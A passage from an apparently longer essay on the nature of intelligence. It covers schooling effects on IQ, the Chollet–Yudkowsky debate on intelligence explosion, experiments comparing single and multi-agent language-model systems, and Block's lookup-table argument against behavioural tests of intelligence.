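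The second method relies on changes in the law. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts. Young men took an intelligence test when they entered military service, so researchers could compare those who had grown up under the old rule with those under the new one. They estimated that a year of schooling added 3.7 points. The average for all studies of this type was 2.1 points. This is probably the most convincing of the three methods, because pupils had no say in when their district changed the rule. However, it mainly measures the effect on pupils who would otherwise have left as early as they could.

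The third method uses school-entry dates. Two children born a week apart, on either side of the cutoff, are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of school. After allowing for the normal rise in scores with age, these studies found a gain of 5.2 points per year of school. The gain was larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points). The children were about ten years old on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this type that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood.

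Genetic evidence supports the same conclusion. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* used genetic differences between people as a kind of natural experiment and found that schooling and intelligence each affect the other. It estimates that a year of schooling adds about 2.4 points. Nobody has established whether such gains add up over many years, so it would be a mistake to multiply any of these figures by twelve years of schooling.

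Some people in these studies took their last test more than fifty years after leaving school, and those with more schooling still did slightly better than their early scores predicted. If schooling were part of the ability being tested, this advantage should have disappeared once schooling ended. Schooling therefore looks like a cause of higher scores rather than a part of the ability, though something that pupils learned there may be a part of it.

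### General ability or particular skills

Schooling could improve pupils' general ability or a collection of separate skills. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined had used individual tests, which can't distinguish between the two. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had more suitable data from 1,091 people, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland in 1947, when they were eleven. The participants took ten tests of reasoning, memory and speed at about seventy.

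The researchers compared three explanations of why people with more schooling did better on tests at seventy than their childhood scores predicted. The first is that schooling raises g, the general factor, and so raises each test score in proportion to how closely that test is related to g. The second is that schooling raises g and also directly improves scores on particular tests. The third, which fitted the data best, is that schooling improves scores on particular tests without raising g.

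Schooling had its own link with seven of the ten tests, including pattern reasoning and learning pairs of words. The three exceptions all involved holding a short sequence in mind. Improvement in seven skills out of ten is fairly broad, even if it doesn't follow the proportions that g would predict.

An earlier analysis of the same people found that schooling had no significant relation to their reaction times or inspection times, so their gains from school apparently didn't come from faster processing. This is a problem for the theory that faster processing explains differences in intelligence, unless schooling raises test scores without raising intelligence.

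The Scottish results come from one generation in one country, and later work on children suggests otherwise. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) applied a method like the school-entry comparison to 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Schooling improved their knowledge, reasoning on unfamiliar problems and working memory, which is close to what the three exceptions had measured.

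*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests how schooling could help pupils solve kinds of problems they were never taught to solve. Knowledge may give them better strategies, and school may demand more reasoning and memory than a job or unemployment would. If g is a single thing in the brain, improving several skills needn't change it. But if the mutualism theory is right and g only summarises abilities that help one another grow, improving enough of them would raise g.

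To support the learning view, researchers would also have to show that school increases pupils' capacity to learn, because pupils can use that capacity for years without increasing it. They would have to teach adults with different amounts of schooling something equally new to all of them and see who learns it faster. The word-pair task in the Scottish study comes close to such a test, but the ability to learn word pairs seems only weakly related to general ability.

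### Old routines in new ones

Knowledge is also organised. Suppose a child has to work out 47 × 36. If she can only count, she could lay out 47 rows of 36 beans and count to 1,692. If she can add, she could start with 47 and add 47 another 35 times. If she has learned long multiplication, she needs four facts from her times tables and a few additions.

A child who multiplied two numbers by counting out about 1,700 beans, one a second, would take about 28 minutes. A child who counted a thousand times faster would finish in under two seconds, sooner than a child using long multiplication. But if each number had ten digits, the fast counter would need more than 30 million years, while long multiplication would take a hundred facts from the multiplication tables and a page of additions.

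In this case, part of what the child learned passes the test for a constituent. If she forgot how to add, she could no longer do long multiplication, whereas she can do without the teacher who taught her. A pocket calculator would also be missed if somebody took it away, but she could lend it to a friend, which is why it seems natural to call it a tool. (The test isn't perfect. She couldn't multiply without oxygen either, and nobody thinks oxygen is part of arithmetic.)

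But addition is part of one skill, and someone can multiply by rote without being very intelligent. Noticing that a routine learned for one purpose will do for another seems more like intelligence. A defender of the search view can describe this as a search among routines, and that description shows why organisation matters so much. Suppose a problem takes twelve basic steps, with ten possibilities for each, which makes a trillion sequences. If the solver has already grouped useful sets of four steps into routines and knows a hundred of them, the solution takes three routines and there are only a million combinations to try. This reduces the search as much as a millionfold speed-up would, provided the right routines are among the hundred. Solomonoff's proposal that machines should store their earlier solutions relies on the same reduction.

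### Whether intelligence is in the brain or the civilisation

Very few people invented any of the routines they use. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, published two years before his formula, Chollet argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". On this view, as in Turing's cultural search, the community is the main problem solver. He concluded that a better brain alone couldn't make a machine vastly more capable, and that no machine would rapidly improve itself.

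Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

Chollet inferred from the no-free-lunch theorem that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem's conditions don't hold in the real world, where some learners are more general than others.

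His example is a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Another follows Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives 5/6. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the second predictor will do about as well as the first within a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more general still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person notices the cycle and predicts every toss.

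The greater generality here belongs to the learner, not its surroundings, which counts against Chollet's view. It also supports the learning view, since the first predictor would still give 73% if it ran a thousand times faster.

Chollet also wrote that children who grow up in the wild don't develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later, though he admitted that the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compared this with sight, since the visual cortex also doesn't develop well without light, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Brains can evolve to depend on anything that is always present, and human children have always had other humans around them. So these cases show that normal development depends on human company, but not how much of the resulting intelligence is stored in the people around the child.

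This reply works well for what all children pick up from any human company, but less well for algebra. Children don't develop algebra just by growing up among people, and for most of history they didn't. People had to discover it and then teach it to others.

Chollet also pointed out that people with very high IQs don't achieve proportionally exceptional things, and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had little to work with. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are nearly all alike. Einstein's wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster, so his life can't show what such a brain would do. Likewise, someone who had studied only chimpanzees might have noticed that even the cleverest built no rockets, and wrongly concluded that no primate ever could.

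The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests an objection to locating intelligence in culture. A chimpanzee in a city zoo is surrounded by schools and libraries but gets nothing from them. Culture makes a creature more capable only if the creature can take it in, and that ability is a trait of the individual. A newborn presumably has the beginnings of this ability before anyone teaches her anything. On this view, the capacity for culture is part of intelligence, while culture itself shapes what people become and gives them tools to use.

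Yet one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how much culture contributes. He wrote that a person in 1517 who was shown the design for a modern air conditioner wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He used the example to show how large a gap in ability can be, but people in 1517 presumably had much the same brains as people today. They lacked the physics, and without it they had neither a generator that would propose the design nor a checker that would accept it. They could have built the machine and felt the cold air, but they had no reason to try.

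*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) removes part of the disagreement by using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. In these terms, people have gained a great deal of techne since 1517 without necessarily gaining any intelligence. Chollet's later formula makes a similar division. Under it, a library would score zero, like the ready-made card player, although a whole civilisation could still count as a learner.

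Yudkowsky's main evidence that a single mind can do without civilisation was AlphaGo Zero. Human Go players learn from stronger players and a vast record of past games. AlphaGo Zero overtook them without either, so skill at Go doesn't require human culture. But the program still had to learn from experience, by playing millions of games against itself. Yudkowsky thought machines might learn to reason or do science in a similar way, since humanity had also taught itself. That is possible, but humanity took thousands of years, partly because it takes much longer to get results from the world than from a game of Go.

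The two also disagreed about speed. Chollet claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers ran no faster, progress might be 50 times as fast. He also guessed that computers a thousand times faster, with researchers thinking at their normal speed, would make progress at most five times as fast.

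By the formula for waiting time, the first guess, that progress would be 50 times as fast, requires that researchers currently spend only about 2% of a project waiting for their computers. If the second gain were fivefold, they would be spending about 80% of the project waiting, and faster thought would make progress only 1.25 times as fast. Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to reduce the waiting by choosing smaller experiments. He may be right, but then much of the gain would come from reorganising their work.

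### Many minds on one problem

Chollet's larger system also includes other people, and many minds together don't always do better than one. Yudkowsky cites a chess game that Kasparov played against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Kasparov won, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, presumably because speech is a slow connection between brains. But it was only one game, and the crowd may still have played far better than most of its members would have alone.

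Researchers can run cleaner comparisons with AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, use tools such as web search and react to the results. Copies of one model have the same abilities, so an experimenter can change how they work together and little else. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents working independently, agents with a coordinator who gave out tasks and checked the results, agents debating as equals, and agents with both a coordinator and some direct discussion. All five setups had the same tools and about the same total number of tokens, the short pieces of text in which a model reasons.

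The table gives average success rates for five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Best group | How the best group worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | Coordinator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | Debate |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | Debate |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | Coordinator and discussion |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | Coordinator and discussion |

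Even these figures slightly overstate how well the groups did, because they show the best of four for each task. In the crafting game, the independent group reached only 17.0%.

Kim and colleagues explained the contrast by looking at what the agents did. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news while a second read company filings and a third assessed operations. Crafting a stone wall takes three short steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone, craft the wall. A group of agents assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though neither job needed a separate agent. The group used much of its budget on messages.

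The independent agents did worst overall, averaging 37.0% compared with 46.6% for a single agent. The final step combined their answers without comparing them, and nothing checked them for mistakes, so mistakes went straight into the result.

The same models, with the same amount of computing, therefore did much better or much worse depending on how they were organised. If the financial analysts stopped working as a group, their extra success would disappear, though each agent would be as able as before. Organisation is thus part of the group's ability, but only a favourable circumstance for each agent. Whether it is part of intelligence depends on whether intelligence is attributed to the group or to the agent. For Bostrom's collective superintelligence, it would have to be the group.

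### Why groups lose to a single agent

Kim and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that a group of agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts when the single agent succeeds more often. In 15 of 16 cases from two sets of tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat the single agent. But each case involved only twenty tasks, and the statistical support weakened when the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same set.

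Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another language model playing the customer. In their group, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one operated the database and one advised on company policy. In the 13 comparisons that met their basic checks, the group did worse than a single agent 12 times and tied once. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a group would help, the group did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points.

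Without a limit on computing, the group at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. Poor organisation set the group back by at least as much as a 5.5-fold speed-up would have gained.

The group was rather badly organised, as Yang and Shi acknowledge. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three-quarters of the planner's orders to change a record weren't carried out exactly as written. A better-informed planner might have done better. The result is good evidence that dividing work among agents doesn't automatically help, but weaker evidence against groups in general.

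Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect some loss. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has read and worked out, and M the messages that members of a group produce from C and pass to one another. The data processing inequality states that I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can omit relevant information, but it can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

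They tested this on questions that require several facts in succession, such as where the director of a certain film was born. With equal amounts of reasoning, a single agent was the best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any useful reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across the models and question sets, and the best kind of group, a debate, averaged 38.0%.

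But the theorem applies to ideal readers. A real reader may miss a crucial line in a thousand pages and spot it in a one-page summary. Tran and Kiela accept this, and predict that groups will catch up with a single agent when it makes poor use of long or confusing material. People have this trouble with nearly everything they read, which may be one reason human organisations depend so heavily on summaries and specialists.

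A group can also gain from voting. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) compares giving a fixed computing budget to one stronger agent with dividing it among many weaker ones. Suppose 101 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 58% of the time. Giving all of their computing to one agent is better only if it raises that agent's accuracy above 58%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 101 always gave the same answer, the group would still be right only 51% of the time.

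The advantage can be larger when agents build on one another's partial results. The system in *WybeCoder* (2026) writes computer programs along with proofs that they work, and its agents divide a proof into smaller goals and share what they find. For agents that worked through a problem in sequence, starting a second, separate copy of the system became a better use of extra computing after about 22 calls to the language model. For the organised group, this took about 1,200 calls. Formal proofs are easy to check, so the group could rely on shared results, and extra computing kept improving a single attempt for much longer.

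## Whether understanding is more than finding the right answer

Someone can accept a proof that a computer has checked line by line without seeing why the theorem is true. The same can happen with a school sum. Turing's 1948 report retells a story in which the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, as a small boy, was asked to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 and immediately wrote down 483. Turing presumed that Gauss had used a formula, whereas another child would have added 18 to 15, then 21 to the result, and so on.

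The formula works because the first and last numbers add up to 69, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on inwards. The 14 numbers make seven pairs, and 7 × 69 is 483.

Adding the numbers one by one takes 13 additions. Gauss needs about six steps: he adds the first number to the last, takes three steps to work out how many numbers there are, then multiplies and halves. He saves little on this sum. But if the series had a million numbers, he would still need about six steps, while his classmates would need 999,999 additions. At one step a second, that would take them eleven and a half days. A classmate who added a thousand times faster would beat Gauss only on series of up to about 6,000 numbers.

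### When the shortcut fails

Turing then imagined that the teacher sets six sums. In the first five the numbers are evenly spaced, but the sixth is 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. These numbers go up by 11 each time, except that 112 replaces 111. If Gauss doesn't notice, he will use his formula and get 1,887 instead of the correct 1,888. Turing remarked that the less intelligent children probably wouldn't make this mistake.

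Gauss could check that the series is evenly spaced by subtracting each number from the next. But with 17 numbers, this would take 16 subtractions, as many steps as the additions he wanted to avoid. The shortcut saves work only if he can rely on something quicker, such as the teacher's word that the spacing is even.

If he does spot the 112 and understands why the formula works, he can correct the total to 1,887 + 1, because one number is too big by one. A pupil who had only memorised the formula would have to go back to adding.

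### Understanding why

Philosophers who study knowledge distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why it is so. On a common account, someone who understands why grasps the reason and can explain it and apply it to new cases. A pupil who copies 483 from Gauss's slate knows the answer, but Gauss can also explain why the pairs all have the same total and work out how the answer changes if the teacher crosses out the last number.

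Turing's two sums show that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the right answer. The classmate adds up the sixth series correctly without seeing any pattern in it, while Gauss gets it wrong although he fully understands his formula.

A defender of the search view can describe Gauss's understanding as a very good generator and checker. His generator produces a quick method for a whole family of sums, and a careful checker would have found that the method didn't fit the sixth sum. This description covers most of what the epistemologists' account requires. A good enough generator would also produce explanations, since those too are things a person produces.

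The description may still leave out what connects these abilities. Gauss's repair, his explanation and his answers to new sums all come from one idea, pairing the numbers. Another pupil might learn a separate rule for each kind of sum and memorize a separate answer to each question about it. If she learned enough of them, nobody could tell from her answers that she lacked the idea of pairing.

### Block's conversation machine

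In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined an extreme version of this possibility, a machine that has a separate entry for every case. He used it to challenge the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anybody says. That definition grew out of Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block was asking what it takes to have thought or reason at all, not what makes one person cleverer than another.

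English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every such conversation in which at least one party responds sensibly throughout. To make the responses convincing, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth. The programmers could also arrange their work as a tree, with one prepared response to each thing the judge might say at each point, so that the machine would only have to follow a branch.

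Such a machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it doesn't show how good he is at chess.

One could object that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that people might build a machine that can learn and solve problems for itself, and its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's doesn't belong to her parents. He also thinks the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent even if its replies weren't second-hand and the same recordings had come about by a cosmic accident, because its internal processing is too simple. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing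 would consist of.

If Block is right, quick and correct answers aren't enough for intelligence. The replies of Block's machine were all generated and checked before the conversation began, so it can answer almost at once, and running it a thousand times faster would make no noticeable difference. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that, with enough memory, a table can reduce computing to a minimum.

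The example is also a problem for the learning view. Suppose the judge spends half an hour teaching the machine a new card game and half an hour playing it. The machine would appear to learn the game, because the recordings include a sensible response to every possible lesson. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency gives the right result here, but only because it takes account of what a system had before the lessons started.

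### How big the table would be

Block estimated the size of the tree. Psychologists had calculated that there are about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word English sentences. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. The tree would be smaller, because it needs only one response to each of the judge's fifty remarks, but it would still have about 10^750 branches.

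Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation a physically possible lookup table could handle. He assumed that every region of the universe could store information as densely as physics might conceivably allow, which gave a limit of about 10^200 bits. English text carries roughly one bit per character, and each extra bit of conversation doubles the size of the table. The largest possible table would therefore cover about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much, the table could handle only about three more minutes of conversation.

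One successful conversation doesn't show that a machine could have handled others, because it might have a small table that happens to contain the right replies. Shieber deals with this by sampling, as a pollster would. Suppose a judge chooses 100 tests at random, and the machine responds sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would do this well less than once in 500 attempts. With 1,000 tests, it would do so about once in 10^27 attempts. A machine that passes can therefore almost certainly handle a vast number of conversations that nobody has tried, more than could be stored in the universe.

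The judge has to choose the tests without help from the machine's makers. If she agrees to ask only about topics they have prepared, the transcript will impress onlookers but prove nothing. In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) argues that the time needed for communication further lowers the limit on the conversation's length, until it is too short to count as a Turing test.

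In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson considers how a sceptic about machine intelligence could object that the table works but needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. To extend this objection to all programs, the sceptic would have to claim that any program that passed the test would also need exponentially growing resources. Human brains are some evidence against that claim, since they manage long conversations despite their limited size.

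### The Summation Room

These calculations show that a good conversationalist must be doing something other than looking up replies, but they don't show what it is. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, approached this question through a task that people understand much better than conversation. He was answering the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room with a book that tells him which Chinese characters to hand back when people pass him messages in Chinese. The people outside find his replies natural, but Searle doesn't understand Chinese. Levesque thought Searle's argument depended on what kind of book he used.

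In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their total. Book A has a chapter for each possible first number, a section for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, with the total given at the last level. Someone who uses Book A isn't adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, which Levesque puts at about 10^100.

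Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a table of single-digit sums and instructions for adding the columns from right to left, carrying when necessary. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised Book B would really be adding, because most people add this way.

Book B has a table too, so the presence of a table can't be what matters. Levesque also describes a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, which he thought was at the limit of what engineers could build. A person who used it repeatedly to total twenty numbers would still be adding, though in an unusual way. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could look up the answer in one step, and Levesque wouldn't say that this person knew how to add. On this account, knowing how to add is a general competence. The longer procedure is easy to extend to a list of any length, while a single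 look-up gives no hint of how to add more numbers.

Levesque concludes that nobody can fake sums of this size. The only feasible way to get them right is to break the numbers into parts, work on the parts and combine the results, and any procedure that does this for arbitrary numbers is addition. He thinks an unlimited conversation in Chinese would be even harder to fake. This is plausible but less certain, because mathematicians know what methods of addition look like and nobody has a comparable account of conversation.

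A person can also have this competence without understanding why the method works. Levesque says that someone who has memorised Book B needn't realise that he is adding, or even that the marks on the paper are numbers. He could total any list correctly but couldn't explain why he carries a digit to the next column. He also couldn't do what Gauss did, because nothing in his instructions would lead him to look for pairs. The argument from size therefore rules out a giant table, but it doesn't rule out following instructions by rote. To find out whether he understands, a teacher would have to ask for explanations and set problems that Book B doesn't cover.

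### What the size of the table doesn't settle

Block anticipated the objection that his machine was impossible. He took the definition of intelligence as sensible conversation to be a claim about a concept, and a single imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. For example, a rhombus refutes the definition of a square as a figure with four equal sides, even if nobody can draw one.

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. The arguments about the machine's size show that, for any machine that could exist, a long, unrestricted conversation is excellent evidence of more than memorised replies. They don't show that intelligence consists of sensible conversation, so a philosopher who wants a definition still has to deal with Block's argument.

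Block also suggested that his machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and the machine's recordings could be made as small as necessary. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whether or not its matter is infinitely divisible. Block's argument about concepts doesn't depend on the machine being physically possible.

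Another way to resist Block's argument is to question whether the machine is as stupid as he claims. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, supposes that scientists have built a working computer model of a human mind. Programmers often make software faster by calculating results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could in principle do this to the model for every possible hour-long conversation, and the result would be Block's table. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the model, with "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan". He argues that people who would call the model intelligent can't dismiss the table out of hand.

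This weakens Block's appeal to the programmers, because no programmer thought of the replies. But the same procedure would turn Book B into Book A, and someone who follows the trail through Book A to a ready-made total still doesn't seem to be adding. The adding took place when the procedure compiled the book, and it would be natural to say that any thinking likewise took place when the procedure compiled the table. McDermott would answer that this is to consider only the person looking things up and ignore the table as a whole. Neither side can test its intuition, since no one will ever meet such a machine.

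### Speed as a condition of intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted the definition that Block attacked, but added a restriction from Newell and Simon's account of problem solving. With this restriction, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids an exponential explosion of search. According to Block, Dennett raised the point at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of the paper.

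This makes efficiency necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. A machine that instantly produced nonsense would fail, and so would one that produced good replies through a search that grew unmanageably large. Similarly, a mind that took a year over each reply couldn't hold an hour's conversation, however wise it was. A large enough speed-up would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help a machine that talks nonsense. This suggests that speed can be a condition of acting intelligently in a world with deadlines, while something else accounts for the quality of what one does.

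Turing's test doesn't reward speed as such. McDermott points out that Block's table would have to include the timing of each keystroke. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would become suspicious if both answers appeared at the same speed, so a very fast machine would have to slow down to pass.

Block thought the amended definition might exclude people if it requires a mind to avoid exponential growth altogether, since human minds may only postpone that growth for long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, he thought, some version of his own machine might qualify by using Basic English, which has only 850 words, and a few conversational tricks.

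Shieber's calculation makes the second possibility hard to believe. A choice among 850 equally likely words carries almost ten bits, but he allowed only five bits a word, and the table still ran out within a minute. The tricks might help, but then the machine would no longer work by memory alone. Shieber also notes that the storage in Block's machine, not the search, grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so he would rule out storage that grows this way.

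But Block is right that either restriction gives up the idea that only behaviour matters, because each sets a condition on how a machine arrives at its replies. He had set out to prove that such a condition is needed. Shieber shows that behaviour can reveal whether a machine meets it.

Block offered another counterexample, which avoids the combinatorial explosion. A computer could imitate a person by calculating the movement of every particle in her body, or the state of every neuron. It could run for a decade as easily as for an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations. Block thought such a machine was arguably not intelligent. If so, Aaronson's fast Einstein, simulated neuron by neuron, wouldn't be intelligent either, even if he discovered relativity in an afternoon. But Block left his argument for this claim incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block said in 2002 that the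 claim went too far. Without it, Block's case against the giant table gives no reason to deny that the simulated Einstein thinks.

### Whether a chess player's reasoning is search

A mind that avoids the combinatorial explosion must have some way to ignore most possibilities. Some people who reflect on how they play chess conclude that they aren't searching at all.

Suppose a player with the black pieces is behind and short of time. One of her rooks attacks the pawn that shields White's king, and her bishop will attack it too once her other rook moves. If White can put a bishop in front of the king, her attack is over, so she has to act immediately. Most moves with the blocking rook would let White give check with the queen and then bring the bishop across. She finds three that wouldn't and plays one of them, even though it loses the rook. From then on, she looks for checks that leave White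 no good reply, until she wins.

At each point she worked out what her next move had to achieve and then looked for moves that achieved it. Her requirements depended on the clock as well as the board, and in another game they might have depended on her opponent's style or her standing in the tournament. Her method is more like Gauss's pairing than like trying out moves. On this view, the better someone is at finding such requirements, the less they have to search.

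One reply is that alpha-beta pruning also lets a chess program skip most of its search if it tries strong moves first, so a player who quickly thinks of the right move may simply be very good at ordering moves.

That reply is partly right, but even with perfect ordering, a program would have to examine billions of positions to look twelve steps ahead. The player had little to search mainly because she chose forcing moves. If every check leaves White two legal replies, four checks in a row lead to at most 16 lines of play, while eight ordinary moves with 35 options each lead to more than two trillion. A program that considered only checks would have just as little to search.

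The player's account of her own thinking also can't show that she didn't search. She may have considered and rejected many moves too quickly to notice. Even by her own account, she compared several rook moves and dropped the ones that failed, which is a short process of guessing and checking with a strict test.

The stronger part of the objection is that the player found her requirements herself, to suit one position she had probably never seen before, and could reason in the same way about a legal dispute or a leaking roof. A program's move ordering comes from its designers or its training before the game begins, and it applies only to chess. A defender of the search view can say that she searched among possible descriptions of the position, much as Newell and Simon suggested for the solver of the tile puzzle. But this only redescribes what she did unless someone can say what the candidates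 were and how she tested them. They could then work out how much she would gain by searching the candidates a thousand times faster.
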